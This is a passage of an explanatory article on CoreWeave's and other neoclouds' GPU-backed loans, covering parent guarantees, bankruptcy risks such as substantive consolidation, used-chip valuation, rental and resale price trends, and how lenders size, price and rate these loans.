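| The full $3 billion | $2.45 billion (81.7%) | $0.75 billion (15%) |

The lender can't collect more than it is owed in total. If the subsidiary's assets fetched $2.9 billion, the lender would need only $100 million from the parent. The noteholders would share the other $1.1 billion and recover 22%.

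The lender's recovery can also depend on whether it sells the GPUs before or after the parent files for bankruptcy, because a creditor's claim is generally based on what the debtor owes on the filing date. If the lender sells the GPUs and applies the $2 billion to the loan before the parent files, the guarantee covers only the remaining $1 billion. A lender that expects the parent to go bankrupt therefore has some reason to delay the sale, although the GPUs may lose more value in the meantime than the lender would gain from the larger claim.

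According to *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave reported $5.273 billion of debt without recourse to the parent at the end of September. The seven chip-backed loans came to $17.6 billion, so the parent guaranteed at least $12.4 billion of them, about 60% as much as it owed on the notes. If the whole group failed and the lenders could claim every guaranteed dollar, noteholders would receive about 63 cents of each dollar they shared with those lenders. The guarantees would cost noteholders nothing if customers kept paying and the subsidiaries repaid their loans.

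A parent company's noteholders may find it hard to have its guarantee of a subsidiary's loan set aside. Bankruptcy law lets a company undo some deals in which it took on an obligation for too little in return, but a parent generally benefits from money lent to its subsidiary because it owns shares in it.

DDTL 4.0 is the main exception. A copy of CoreWeave's filing on FinancialReports, a website that collects company documents, describes a limited guarantee dated 30 March 2026, under which the parent is liable only for specified "bad acts". In property lending, where such guarantees are common, these acts usually include fraud and misuse of the lender's cash, and often putting the subsidiary into bankruptcy. If Meta stopped paying and no bad act had occurred, the lenders could claim only against the subsidiary and its own subsidiaries.

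CoreWeave announced a similar loan in December 2026, DDTL 4.5, for up to about $4.3 billion. Lenders will rely on another Meta contract and the GPUs that serve it, with no recourse to the parent. This should help the parent's noteholders, because they won't have to share its other assets with these lenders, as long as the parent doesn't put in more of its own money to get the loan on those terms.

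### Keeping the companies apart

The subsidiary protects its lenders only if a court treats it as a separate company. In rare cases, a bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies and cancel the guarantees between them, a remedy called substantive consolidation.

The DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 agreement contains many promises that would help the lenders oppose combining the subsidiary's assets and debts with the parent's in bankruptcy. The subsidiary must keep its own bank accounts, books and financial statements. It must also send its own invoices, do business in its own name, deal with the rest of the group on commercial terms, and never take on another company's debts. The lenders would cite these promises as evidence that nobody thought they were lending to a single company. A noteholder might reply that the same people run both companies. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael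 Intrator, signed the 2025 amendment for both the subsidiary and the parent. But shared managers are normal in corporate groups, and a court would probably want much more evidence than that.

In *Owens Corning* (2005), the leading case in the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, banks had lent a building-materials company $2 billion, and its subsidiaries had guaranteed the loan. Other creditors supported a plan that would have treated the group as a single company, which would have made the guarantees worthless. The court rejected the consolidation. It held that a court may consolidate companies over a creditor's objection only if they had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or if their affairs are so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor.

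In the example above, consolidation would help noteholders only if the parent had guaranteed the loan. The lender would normally keep its lien on the subsidiary's $2 billion of assets and have one unsecured claim for the $1 billion shortfall. Noteholders would then recover 20%, compared with 15% without consolidation if the parent had guaranteed the loan and 24% if it hadn't. CoreWeave's noteholders might therefore want a court to consolidate the parent with the DDTL 2.1 borrower but not with the DDTL 4.0 borrower.

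### General Growth Properties

A much more likely threat to the lenders is that the subsidiary files for bankruptcy together with its parent. Lenders try to prevent this by requiring the subsidiary to have an independent manager or director with no other connection to the group. The subsidiary's founding documents usually prohibit it from filing without that person's vote. The DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 agreement requires at least one such manager approved by the lenders.

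The bankruptcy of General Growth Properties, one of the largest owners of American shopping malls, showed the limits of this protection in April 2009. The group had about $27 billion of debt, much of it mortgages that separate subsidiaries owed on individual malls. The malls were mostly profitable, but the financial crisis had closed the market in which the group refinanced its mortgages. The parent put itself and many of its mall subsidiaries into Chapter 11, including some that were paying their loans on time and had no mortgage due for a year or more.

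Several lenders asked the court to dismiss the subsidiaries' cases. They argued that solvent companies with paying tenants had no reason to be in bankruptcy, and that the group had replaced some of the independent managers shortly before the filing. Judge Allan Gropper refused, holding that a company need not be insolvent to file and that the subsidiaries could consider the needs of the group, since the mortgages would all have to be refinanced eventually. The independent managers were not there just to protect the lenders, because under Delaware law the managers of a solvent company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the shareholder here was the parent.

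The mall lenders still benefited because the malls were held in separate companies. The judge did not consolidate the companies, and each lender kept its lien on the mall it had financed. The lenders continued to receive interest while the group used the malls' spare cash, and most had their repayment dates extended instead of losing principal.

That outcome would be much worse for a chip lender than for a mall lender. A well-located mall may be worth as much in five years as it is today, so its lender can usually accept a long extension, but GPUs might have little value left by then. The chip lender would also have to argue about adequate protection, just as if it had lent to the parent.

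Lenders changed their loan documents after the General Growth case. Many of these documents now require a subsidiary's independent managers to put the subsidiary and its creditors first, and require that lenders get notice before anyone replaces those managers. CoreWeave's agreement for DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 requires the borrower's directors to use independent judgment and not simply follow another company's instructions. These terms make a bankruptcy filing harder to arrange, but courts are reluctant to enforce an agreement that takes away a company's right to file altogether.

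A bad-acts guarantee can also discourage a filing by making the parent liable for the whole loan if it puts the subsidiary into bankruptcy. This deterrent is much weaker when the parent is already bankrupt, because its noteholders would bear most of the cost of the new claim.

### If the company that runs the machines fails

A subsidiary with a wealthy customer and its own bank account still depends on its parent. The parent employs the engineers, writes the software and usually deals with the landlord and the electricity supplier. If it stops doing this work, the customer can stop paying, which would soon leave the subsidiary without cash.

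Under the DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 agreement, a bankruptcy filing by the parent is an event of default, even if the subsidiary has made every payment. The lenders could then demand the whole loan at once, unless the subsidiary had filed too. But the subsidiary could not repay billions of dollars on demand, so it would probably file as well, and the lenders would end up in the court proceedings they had tried to avoid. While the customer is paying, the lenders would often do better to agree to wait.

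The lenders also have a pledge over the subsidiary's shares. They could sell the shares to another operator to transfer the GPUs, the contract and the bank accounts together, which would be faster than transferring each separately. But the parent owns the shares, so once it has filed for bankruptcy, the lenders need the court's permission to sell them.

Much would then depend on whether the bankrupt parent keeps or rejects its agreement to run the machines. If the parent rejects it, the lenders could protect the rest of their cash by using some of the customer's payments for electricity and staff, even though the loan agreement puts their interest and principal first.

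CoreWeave's agreement addresses some of these problems. The company must seek access agreements with its data-centre landlords. These typically let a lender enter a building for a limited time to operate, sell or remove its collateral. If losing a lease causes a breach of a customer contract, CoreWeave has 90 days to find a replacement. For customer contracts longer than three years, it must extend the manufacturer's warranty on the servers to match, if the extension costs no more than 2% of the servers' price. According to Cape Fear, the collateral for DDTL 4.5 includes the agreement for the site in Dalton, Georgia, which should make it easier for a new operator to leave the GPUs where they are.

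Lenders to xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, can reportedly take over its Colossus computing cluster and rent it to someone else if xAI defaults. They could then earn income from the GPUs without first moving them, avoiding some of the loss in value that comes from removing GPUs from a working data centre.

Lenders who took over the chips in xAI's Colossus data centre would still need somebody to run them. xAI built Colossus for its own models, so there may be no outside customer whose payments would continue after a default. The lenders would have to find an operator and new customers while keeping the power and cooling running. Demand for AI computing might be weak at the time, since a fall in demand is one of the likelier reasons for xAI to default. If the company that owned the chips had itself filed for Chapter 11, the automatic stay would also block the takeover until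 the court allowed it. The right to take over the chips is therefore worth most if a separate company owns them and the lenders have already lined up an operator who can start within days.

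## What used AI chips are worth to a lender

A lender that takes over a defaulted borrower's GPUs can sell them or find someone to keep them running. Depending on which it does, it may recover its whole loan or about half of it.

### Four values for the same machines

The small neocloud in the earlier examples paid $100 million for its GPUs and the equipment around them. A year later it still owes $83.6 million.

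Cost is the easiest value to establish, but nobody will pay it for year-old equipment.

Book value is cost less depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost over the years the company expects to use the equipment. If a company buys $100 million of chips, expects to use them for six years and spreads the cost evenly, their book value after one year is $83.3 million.

Resale value is what a buyer would pay for the unplugged equipment alone. According to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), GPUs lose about 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold fairly steady for two to four years. At the low end, GPUs with a list price of $100 million would raise about $60 million in an orderly sale, which allows a reasonable time to find buyers, and perhaps $40 million in a forced sale. Barkr sells lenders insured valuations of their collateral, so it benefits when they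 lend against GPUs.

The last value is for a working cluster, with its power, network, staff and paying customer. The small neocloud's customer has four years left on a contract that brings in $30 million a year after running costs. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth about $95 million today.

| Value after one year | Amount | Share of the $83.6 million loan it would repay |
|---|---|---|
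| Cost | $100 million | none, since nobody will pay it |
| Book value over six years | $83.3 million | none, since it is not an offer |
| Orderly resale | $60 million | 72% |
| Forced resale | $40 million | 48% |
| Working cluster with its customer | $95 million | 100% |

Most of the premium for a working cluster comes from what its customer pays. If that customer left and a new one paid only $30 million a year, the cluster would earn $20 million after running costs. It would then be worth about $63 million, only slightly more than an orderly sale would raise.

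### What a lender loses by dismantling a cluster

In Barkr's experience, the sale price of a GPU depends most on whether it sits in a working building with secure power. Racks of AI servers draw 50 to 120 kilowatts each, more than conventional data centres can supply to a rack, so many data centre owners couldn't run them. A lender with GPUs in a warehouse is selling to the few buyers who have spare power.

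The network also loses value when a lender breaks up a cluster. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, and engineers plan the cables and switches for one building. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents GPUs both to and from others, wrote in December 2026 that rents were still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast connections (凤凰网, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). If Musk is right, a lender that breaks up a 20,000-GPU cluster moves its collateral from the stronger market to the weaker one. But small lots are easier to sell. Barkr found that complete eight-GPU servers sold about four times faster than single cards, and far more companies can afford a few servers than a whole cluster.

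Staff are harder to value because they can leave. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that much of a cluster's value depends on operators who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable. Little of this is written down. Faults are common enough for that knowledge to matter. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 220 of them caused by GPU and memory faults. That rate is about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs, or five a week in a cluster of 3,000. A restart probably fixes some of them, so a buyer would have to replace fewer than 9% of the GPUs each year. However, some faulty GPUs produce wrong results without crashing, so a buyer who can't question the old operators has to test every machine or bid less.

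### Rents since 2023

Most GPU rentals are private contracts, so price data come from surveys, advertised rates and a limited number of reported deals. Prices differ between these sources. In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rate among 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

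The H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it arrived in 2023 and for more than $8 at its peak, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Rents then fell as supply caught up. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), an investment commentary, puts the fall at about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025. On 17 December 2025 the H100 rented for around $2.10 an hour, according to Silicon Data figures in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar.

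Rents had already begun to recover in the contract market. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI coding tools had grown quickly, and memory chips had become so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made existing ones scarcer. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

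The sharpest rise came that autumn, for newer chips. Rents for the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose 48% between late August and late November, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*. From May to November, Silicon Data's B200 prices rose 28% on the spot market, 22% for twelve-month contracts and 14% for twenty-four-month contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, and rents for the older H100 and A100 rose by less. Prices rose less for longer contracts, so renters probably didn't expect the high prices to last.

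Rents for AI chips had begun to fall by the end of November. Parekh reports that an index of actual deals for the newer B300 was down 24% from mid-October. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The AI developer Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. Contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, which 凤凰网 describes as the first monthly fall on record for most contracts.

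SemiAnalysis attributed the November price fall to new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, AI developers and large cloud companies had taken nearly all new GPUs on contracts of up to five years. This left few to rent for shorter periods, which distorted short-term prices. Several hundred megawatts of new capacity then came onto the market for 2027, much of it for contracts of one to three years. If SemiAnalysis is right, the autumn peak price applied to small quantities, and a lender with tens of thousands of GPUs to place could not have expected to get it.

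Demand may still weaken. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that prices for AI services have fallen while the cost of renting GPUs has risen, and that businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply even though they use it more. AI developers can't pay rising rents indefinitely if their income per unit of computing keeps falling.

### Resale prices, and why they can move differently

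Resale prices are even less certain. Barkr's resale index, built from public listings and its own record of deals, reached a high of 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. Barkr put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, down from more than $40,000 in late 2023. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, which Harrison wrote for a reseller of used IT equipment, gives a range of $15,000 to $20,000. For a lender holding 10,000 H100s, the difference between the midpoints of these ranges is $100 million. Barkr's use of listings may explain part of the gap, since sellers of GPUs, like those who rent them out, often ask for more than they get.

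A GPU's resale price should equal the rent a buyer expects it to earn over its remaining life, less running costs, discounted to today. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server rent for $2.35 an hour, 8,000 hours a year, and cost $0.60 an hour to house and power. The GPU earns $14,000 after these costs in the first year, and buyers expect it to be worthless after three years. At a discount rate of 15%, it is worth about $23,000 to a buyer who expects the rent to fall by 25% a year, and about $32,000, or 39% more, to a buyer who expects the rent to stay the same.

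Suppose the rent rises by 40%. The GPU's value rises by about 28% if the buyer expects the increase to last a year, and by about 59% if the buyer expects rents to stay 40% above their old path. The second figure is higher than 40% because running costs don't rise with the rent. Resale prices can therefore move by much less or much more than rents, depending on how long buyers expect a change to last.

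Barkr argues that the resale and rental markets for GPUs have separated because companies buy them partly for control over their data and predictable costs, which they value regardless of the hourly rent. It compares GPUs with container ships, whose resale value falls much less than freight rates in a bad season. The comparison is imperfect because a ship's earnings can recover when trade does, while an older GPU also has to compete with faster models every year.

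Barkr also overstates how far resale prices separated from rents. It measures the fall in rents, 60% to 70%, from their 2024 peak, but it measures resale prices from July 2024, after the worst of the shortage. From its own peak, the H100's resale price had fallen by at least a quarter. In the winter before Barkr published, SemiAnalysis's contract rents and Barkr's resale index both rose. Expensive memory probably helped both, because buyers who can't get a new server at a reasonable price will pay more for a used one. That support would disappear if memory became cheap again.

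Lenders can also overstate the danger if they ignore repayments. Feeley does this in an example of a $1 billion cluster with a $700 million loan. If resale prices fell 57% in two years, as H100 rents did, the collateral would be worth $430 million, which is $270 million less than the original loan. But on the small neocloud's five-year schedule, the lender would be owed only about $459 million by then, so the shortfall would be about $29 million. Falling resale prices do much more harm to a lender whose loan is not yet being paid down, or to the holder of a bond that repays no principal until it matures.

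### The argument over a six-year life

CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also adopted six years, and Meta adopted five and a half. Amazon later cut the period to five years for some of its servers, which reduced its net income by $677 million over the first nine months of 2025. Nebius lengthened its period from four years to five in January 2026.

The useful life a company assumes for its equipment can greatly change its reported profit. If all of CoreWeave's $1.1 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026 came from equipment depreciated over six years, depreciating it over four would have raised the charge to $1.65 billion and the quarter's pre-tax loss from $740 million to almost $1.3 billion.

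Kshirsagar argues that older chips will not sell for enough to justify assuming a useful life of five or six years. Nvidia sells over $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for older chips is much smaller. Each new generation arrives before that market has absorbed the last. Many potential buyers already own data centres and are trying to rent out their own surplus. Newer chips also do more work per unit of electricity, so an operator with limited power earns more by replacing old chips than by running them.

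Kshirsagar cited falling rents as evidence of weak demand for older chips, but rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026. The power argument depends on how much more efficient the new chips are. The Princeton article puts the gain at about 25 times. In Nvidia's own benchmark results, which Barkr cites, the B200 does about 2.2 times as much work as an H100 when adapting an existing model. The B200 uses up to 1,000 watts against the H100's 700, so it does about 1.5 times as much work per watt on that task. The gain is larger for some other uses.

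Suppose an operator has enough power for 1,000 old GPUs or 700 new ones. The old ones rent for $2.35 an hour and the new ones for $5, so at 8,000 hours a year the old ones would bring in $18.8 million and the new ones $28 million. The new GPUs would cost $35 million at $50,000 each, and the extra rent would take almost four years to cover that. If the operator could sell the old GPUs for $20,000 each, it would take about 20 months. But the buyer would need power too, so that resale price is hard to get when power is short everywhere.

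The operators' best evidence is that customers keep using old chips. Microsoft retired cloud servers based on Nvidia's V100 in September 2025, after about seven and a half years by Barkr's reckoning, and some H100 customers have contracts until 2028. The prices of long contracts also imply that GPUs keep earning, though at lower rents. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the rent for a GB300 at $6.75 an hour for one year and about $4.00 for six years at a fixed price. Ignoring discounting, the six-year price is equivalent to $6.75 an hour for the first year and an average of $3.45, about half as much, for the next five.

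A six-year life can therefore be reasonable even though the book value in the early years is far too high for a lender to rely on. Accounting rules allow this because US companies generally have to write equipment down only if the undiscounted cash they expect from it is less than its book value. The small neocloud expects $120 million over four years from GPUs with a book value of $83.3 million, so it would not have to write them down even though it could sell them for only $60 million.

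### Fire sales of specialised equipment

Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explained why lenders can recover much less than an asset's ordinary value. The companies that can make the best use of a specialised asset are usually in the same industry as its owner. The trouble that bankrupts the owner often leaves them short of cash and unable to borrow when the asset comes up for sale. The asset then goes to an outsider, who bids less because they have to hire people to run it and worry about overpaying. A GPU cluster might be worth $80 million to a rival neocloud and $50 million to an investment fund. If no rival can raise the money, the lender gets about $50 million. Lenders who foresee this will lend less in good times.

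Pulvino (1998), in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, tested the idea on used narrow-body aircraft that US airlines sold between 1978 and 1991. Aircraft of the same model and age are easy to compare, so Pulvino could estimate a normal price for each sale. Airlines with heavy debts and little cash sold at a discount of about 14% when the industry was depressed, but not when it was healthy. Banks and other financial buyers paid about 30% less than the normal price in depressed years. A 1999 follow-up study found that airlines in Chapter 11 got no better prices for their aircraft than airlines in liquidation.

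In *Does Industry-Wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?*, Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan (2007) studied how much creditors recovered from American companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999. They counted an industry as distressed if its typical company's shares had fallen by at least 30% in a year. Creditors recovered roughly 10 to 15 cents less on the dollar when the defaulting company's industry was distressed. The loss was larger when the industry's assets were hard to use elsewhere and its surviving companies were short of cash, as the fire-sale theory predicts, though a general fall in the value of the business could explain some of the loss.

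In *Collateral Pricing* (2009), Benmelech and Bergman found that US airlines paid lower interest and could borrow a larger share of an aircraft's value when they pledged more widely used types, measured by how many were flying and how many airlines flew them. In *Bankruptcy and the Collateral Channel* (2011), they found that when airlines went bankrupt, borrowing became more expensive for other airlines whose debt was secured on the same types of aircraft. A neocloud's failure could affect its competitors in the same way, since most of them have pledged the same few types of Nvidia chip.

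Kermani and Ma (2023) measured liquidation values across many industries in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, using the estimates that companies have to publish in Chapter 11. In the average industry, property and equipment would fetch 35% of their book value in a liquidation. Assets held their value better if they were easy to move, long-lived and not made to order. The estimates may be somewhat low, because a lower estimate makes it easier for a company to pass the best-interests test.

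At 35%, the $46.7 billion of property and equipment that CoreWeave had at the end of June 2026 would fetch about $16.3 billion. The chip-backed loans alone came to $17.6 billion three months later, so equipment suppliers and noteholders would depend on customer contracts, cash and leases for repayment. The 35% is an average across industries very unlike AI computing, so this is only a rough indication of how little the hardware might cover if nobody kept it running.

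### How far GPUs fit the theory

By Kermani and Ma's standards, a GPU has some advantages over most equipment because it is a standard product, fits on a pallet, and comes in models that universities, cloud companies, AI developers and ordinary businesses all use. Barkr found that Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, still sold for $10,000 to $15,000, partly to universities and smaller cloud companies. This wide market is the best reason to expect GPUs to sell for more than a custom-built factory line would.

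GPUs have short useful lives, which is a problem for a lender that may wait months for a court's permission to sell them. Newer systems are also harder to move than older ones. An operator can put an H100 server in many ordinary data centres, but Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems join 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack that needs a specially prepared building. Lenders to CoreWeave's newest projects may therefore have less portable collateral than lenders to its first ones.

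Having many users helps a seller only if they don't all run into trouble at once. Feeley argues that a neocloud's revenue, its collateral and its customers all weaken in the same circumstances. There were signs of this in late 2026, when brokers suspected that some AI startups had committed to more computing than they could use, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Those startups would normally be among the buyers of a failed neocloud's capacity, but they were now competing with it to rent out servers. The discount SpaceX offered on 50,000 H200s also suggests that a large block of chips is hard to rent out quickly, even for an owner in no financial distress, although part of the discount may reflect that tenants could not move in until 2027.

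Lenders may have some protection that was missing in the airline studies, because the industry includes several very rich companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that can buy equipment in a slump when neoclouds cannot. Their purchases would put a floor under prices, but probably a low one, because there are only a few such buyers, they design some of their own AI chips, and they would rather use scarce power for new equipment than for old.

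Export controls bar Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, and Barkr says appraisers often forget to lower their estimates of orderly liquidation value to account for this. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 also restricts renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. 凤凰网 reports that, as a result, about 300 megawatts of computing formerly rented to overseas customers needed new tenants. The controls can therefore reduce the number of buyers while increasing the number of sellers.

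New chips are the more predictable threat to the value of used ones. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million that year to 23.3 million in 2027. Barkr advises lenders whose loans run for more than 18 months to plan for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. It also warns that older GPUs will lose value faster if specialised chips, such as Google's, take over running trained models, because most GPUs do that work once they are too slow to train the newest models.

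Used AI chips have no established appraisal system. McNulty points out that aircraft have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and a resale market that goes back to the 1970s, while GPUs have a few price indices, all recent. Nishball and colleagues add that no active derivatives market exists to show lenders what buyers expect a GPU to be worth in three years. This is a large part of why chip lenders rely mainly on the customer's contract.

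### Chips and powered sites

Feeley argues that lenders to neoclouds should have based their valuations on sites with power rather than on chips. Nvidia makes more GPUs every quarter, but a new power connection takes years. The typical American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. A site that already has power saves its buyer much of that wait, and the buyer can fill it with whatever chips are best at the time. Feeley expects a glut of chips in 2027 while power stays scarce, and expects creditors of failed neoclouds to recover their money mostly from sites.

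Local politics supports this view. Phillips notes that opposition to AI construction was prominent in the November 2026 elections, and restrictions on new data centres make existing ones more valuable. A powered building can also be used for things other than AI, at least if it is near a large city or has good fibre connections nearby.

But the shortage has not been constant. Nishball and colleagues describe data-centre space as the main constraint in 2025. By early 2026 they thought the supply of space had improved considerably and the constraint was chip production, and by the middle of the year it was finance. Barkr points out that no modern GPU data centre has reportedly closed for lack of tenants, but the industry hasn't yet been through a serious fall in demand. Power is scarce largely because so many companies want to plug in GPUs. If demand for AI computing fell enough to create a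 surplus of GPUs, the sites would lose value too. Feeley's prediction works best if chips are plentiful while demand for computing keeps growing. Long-lived assets can also sell for low prices, as bankrupt telecom companies' fibre networks did in the early 2000s.

Even if the sites keep their value, the neocloud's creditors may not receive that value. Many neoclouds lease their buildings, so the landlord owns the land and often the power connection, and creditors gain only if the neocloud pays less than the market rent. If the market rent is $10 million a year and the neocloud pays $7 million for the next ten years, the lease is worth about $18 million at a 10% discount rate. If the market rent fell to $6 million, the lease would be worth nothing to creditors, and the neocloud would do better to reject it.

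A chip lender needs the building for a few years, so that the GPUs can keep earning money until the loan is repaid. The noteholders have more to gain from the years after that, when the building may be worth more with new chips in it. If the chip lender's collateral doesn't include the lease, the noteholders can ask the lender to pay to use the building, and the lender will compare that price with what it would lose by moving the GPUs to a warehouse.

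## How lenders set the size, price and guarantees of chip-backed loans

A lender can't know how much a cluster of GPUs will sell for if the borrower defaults several years later, so it protects itself when it makes the loan. It can lend less than the chips cost, charge more interest, require the borrower to have a creditworthy customer, or ask a richer company to guarantee the loan.

### What a spread implies about default

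A spread is the interest a borrower pays above a nearly riskless benchmark. To break even, a lender needs a spread that covers its average yearly loss:

yearly spread ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default.

If 5% of similar borrowers default each year and the lender loses 40% of the loan each time, it needs about 2 percentage points.

The same formula can also estimate the chance of default from a market price. The most direct price to use is that of a credit default swap, in which one investor pays another a yearly fee to insure a company's debt. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report from mid-October 2026 that put the fee for CoreWeave at about 1,200 basis points, or $1.2 million a year to insure $10 million of debt. If creditors would recover 40%, they would lose 60%, and the implied chance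 of default is 12 / 60, or 20% a year. If they would recover only 20%, the implied chance is 12 / 80, or 15% a year. Over five years, these come to about 67% and 56%. Estimating the chance of default from a swap price therefore requires assuming a recovery rate, which traders usually set at 40% by convention.

These percentages probably overstate the danger. Investors who insure a risky company's debt want a profit on top of their expected losses, especially when many of them fear the same event. If a third of the 1,200 basis points were that kind of compensation, the chance of default at 40% recovery would be about 13% a year instead of 20%. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) says CNBC reported a peak above 1,140 and a later price near 1,038. Axios had the swaps nearing 1,100. All of these quotes are above 1,000, a level that an analyst at S&P Global told CNBC is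 generally a sign of distress.

### The race between the loan and the chips

The advance rate is the share of the equipment's cost that the lender finances. Suppose the hardware costs $100 and loses 35% of its value every year, while the borrower repays the principal in five equal yearly instalments. The table gives the unpaid loan as a share of the hardware's value.

| Amount lent | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | After year 4 |
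|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value | $65 | $42 | $27 | $18 |
| $50 loan | 62% | 71% | 73% | 56% |
| $70 loan | 86% | 99% | 102% | 78% |
| $90 loan | 111% | 128% | 131% | 101% |

The $70 loan begins with a $30 cushion. In the first year the hardware loses $35 of value and the borrower repays $14, which uses up most of the cushion, and the second year uses up nearly all the rest. By the fourth year the hardware has so little value left that it loses less than the $14 repayment, and the lender's position improves. Coverage is thinnest at the end of the third year, whatever the size of the loan. At this rate of decline, the lender can stay covered at every year-end only by lending less than about $69.

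No ordinary advance rate would be safe if the borrower repaid no principal before the end of the loan. A $70 loan of this kind would equal 255% of the hardware's value after three years.

The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Barkr estimated a drop of 30% to 40% in the first year, followed by a few fairly steady years. If the hardware lost 35% of its value in the first year and 15% a year after that, it would cover even the $90 loan from the second year on. Sceptics such as the investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry think AI chips have an economic life of two to three years. If they are right, the lender could still be owed $28 on the $70 loan when the hardware was worth almost nothing.

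A lender also has to allow for a bad sale. If the borrower defaulted after three years and a forced sale raised two-thirds of the hardware's ordinary value, or about $18, the lender would lose about 8% of what it was still owed on the $50 loan, 35% on the $70 loan and 49% on the $90 loan. With a 10% chance of default in that year, the lender would need spreads of 0.8, 3.5 and 4.9 points under the formula. Raising the loan from $50 to $70 roughly quadruples the spread the lender needs if the chips are its only source of repayment.

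### Lending against the customer's contract

Chip lenders try to structure loans so that they never have to sell the chips to be repaid. 9fin, a credit news service, reports that demand for CoreWeave's loans in 2026 was strong, partly because of the interest rate. Investors also liked the schedule, which repays all the principal, because their biggest worry was what the chips would be worth when the debt came due. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay published by the venture-capital firm Wing, traces this approach to CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan, in August 2023. The lenders sized that loan so that it would be repaid before the chips became obsolete, using take-or-pay payments, which a strong customer owed whether or not it used the computing capacity.

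A lender that relies on the contract can calculate the size of the loan from the customer's payments. The small neocloud in the earlier examples has $30 million a year left after running costs. If the lender wants that income to be 1.4 times the yearly loan payments, the payments can be at most $21.4 million. Five yearly payments of that size repay a loan of about $81 million at 10% interest, $88 million at 7%, or $72 million at 15%. With a three-year contract at 10%, the loan shrinks to $53 million. A strong customer lets a neocloud borrow more by lowering its interest rate and committing for longer.

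Actual advance rates follow this logic. Data Gravity, citing press reports, puts the rate on the 2023 loan at about 70%. The DDTL 2.1 lenders advanced more against equipment for Microsoft than against equipment for OpenAI, although the same chips might well serve either company. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the loan for Meta that CoreWeave arranged at the end of 2026 was to finance more than 90% of the spending. If lenders relied only on the hardware's value, an advance that large would leave them exposed for most of the loan's life.

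Customers often pay for the part of a chip purchase that the loan doesn't cover. CoreWeave's customers prepay 15% to 25% of a contract's value when they sign, according to the company's 2025 listing documents, which Data Gravity cites. If the small neocloud's customer prepaid 15% of its $200 million contract, that $30 million would cover the rest of a $100 million purchase after a 70% loan, and the neocloud could buy the machines with no money of its own. The lender would have smaller future payments to rely on, which is why several of CoreWeave's loans exclude what the customer has already paid from a contract's value.

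DDTL 5.5, CoreWeave's loan of August 2026, departs from the original design by outlasting its customers' contracts by about two years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In the example above, a loan at its 70% limit peaks at 102% of the hardware's value after three years, about when the average contract ends. The lenders are relying on somebody renting three-year-old chips at a reasonable price. They charge for that risk, and if it goes badly they also have a claim on CoreWeave itself, since the parent company guarantees the loan.

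### How rating agencies treat the loans

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On Moody's scale, Baa3 is the lowest investment-grade rating, and Ba1 and below are junk. CoreWeave has a junk rating from all three of the largest agencies, but Moody's rated DDTL 4.0, the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, A3, which is four steps above the best junk rating.

Both ratings can be right because repayment of the loan depends mostly on Meta, not CoreWeave. A separate subsidiary owes DDTL 4.0 and repays it from Meta's contract payments. Data Gravity concludes that Moody's was in effect rating the customer and not the chips. The loan's rating is still a few steps below Meta's own, which is in the AA range, probably because Meta pays only if CoreWeave delivers. DDTL 5.0, whose two customers lack investment-grade ratings, received a Ba2.

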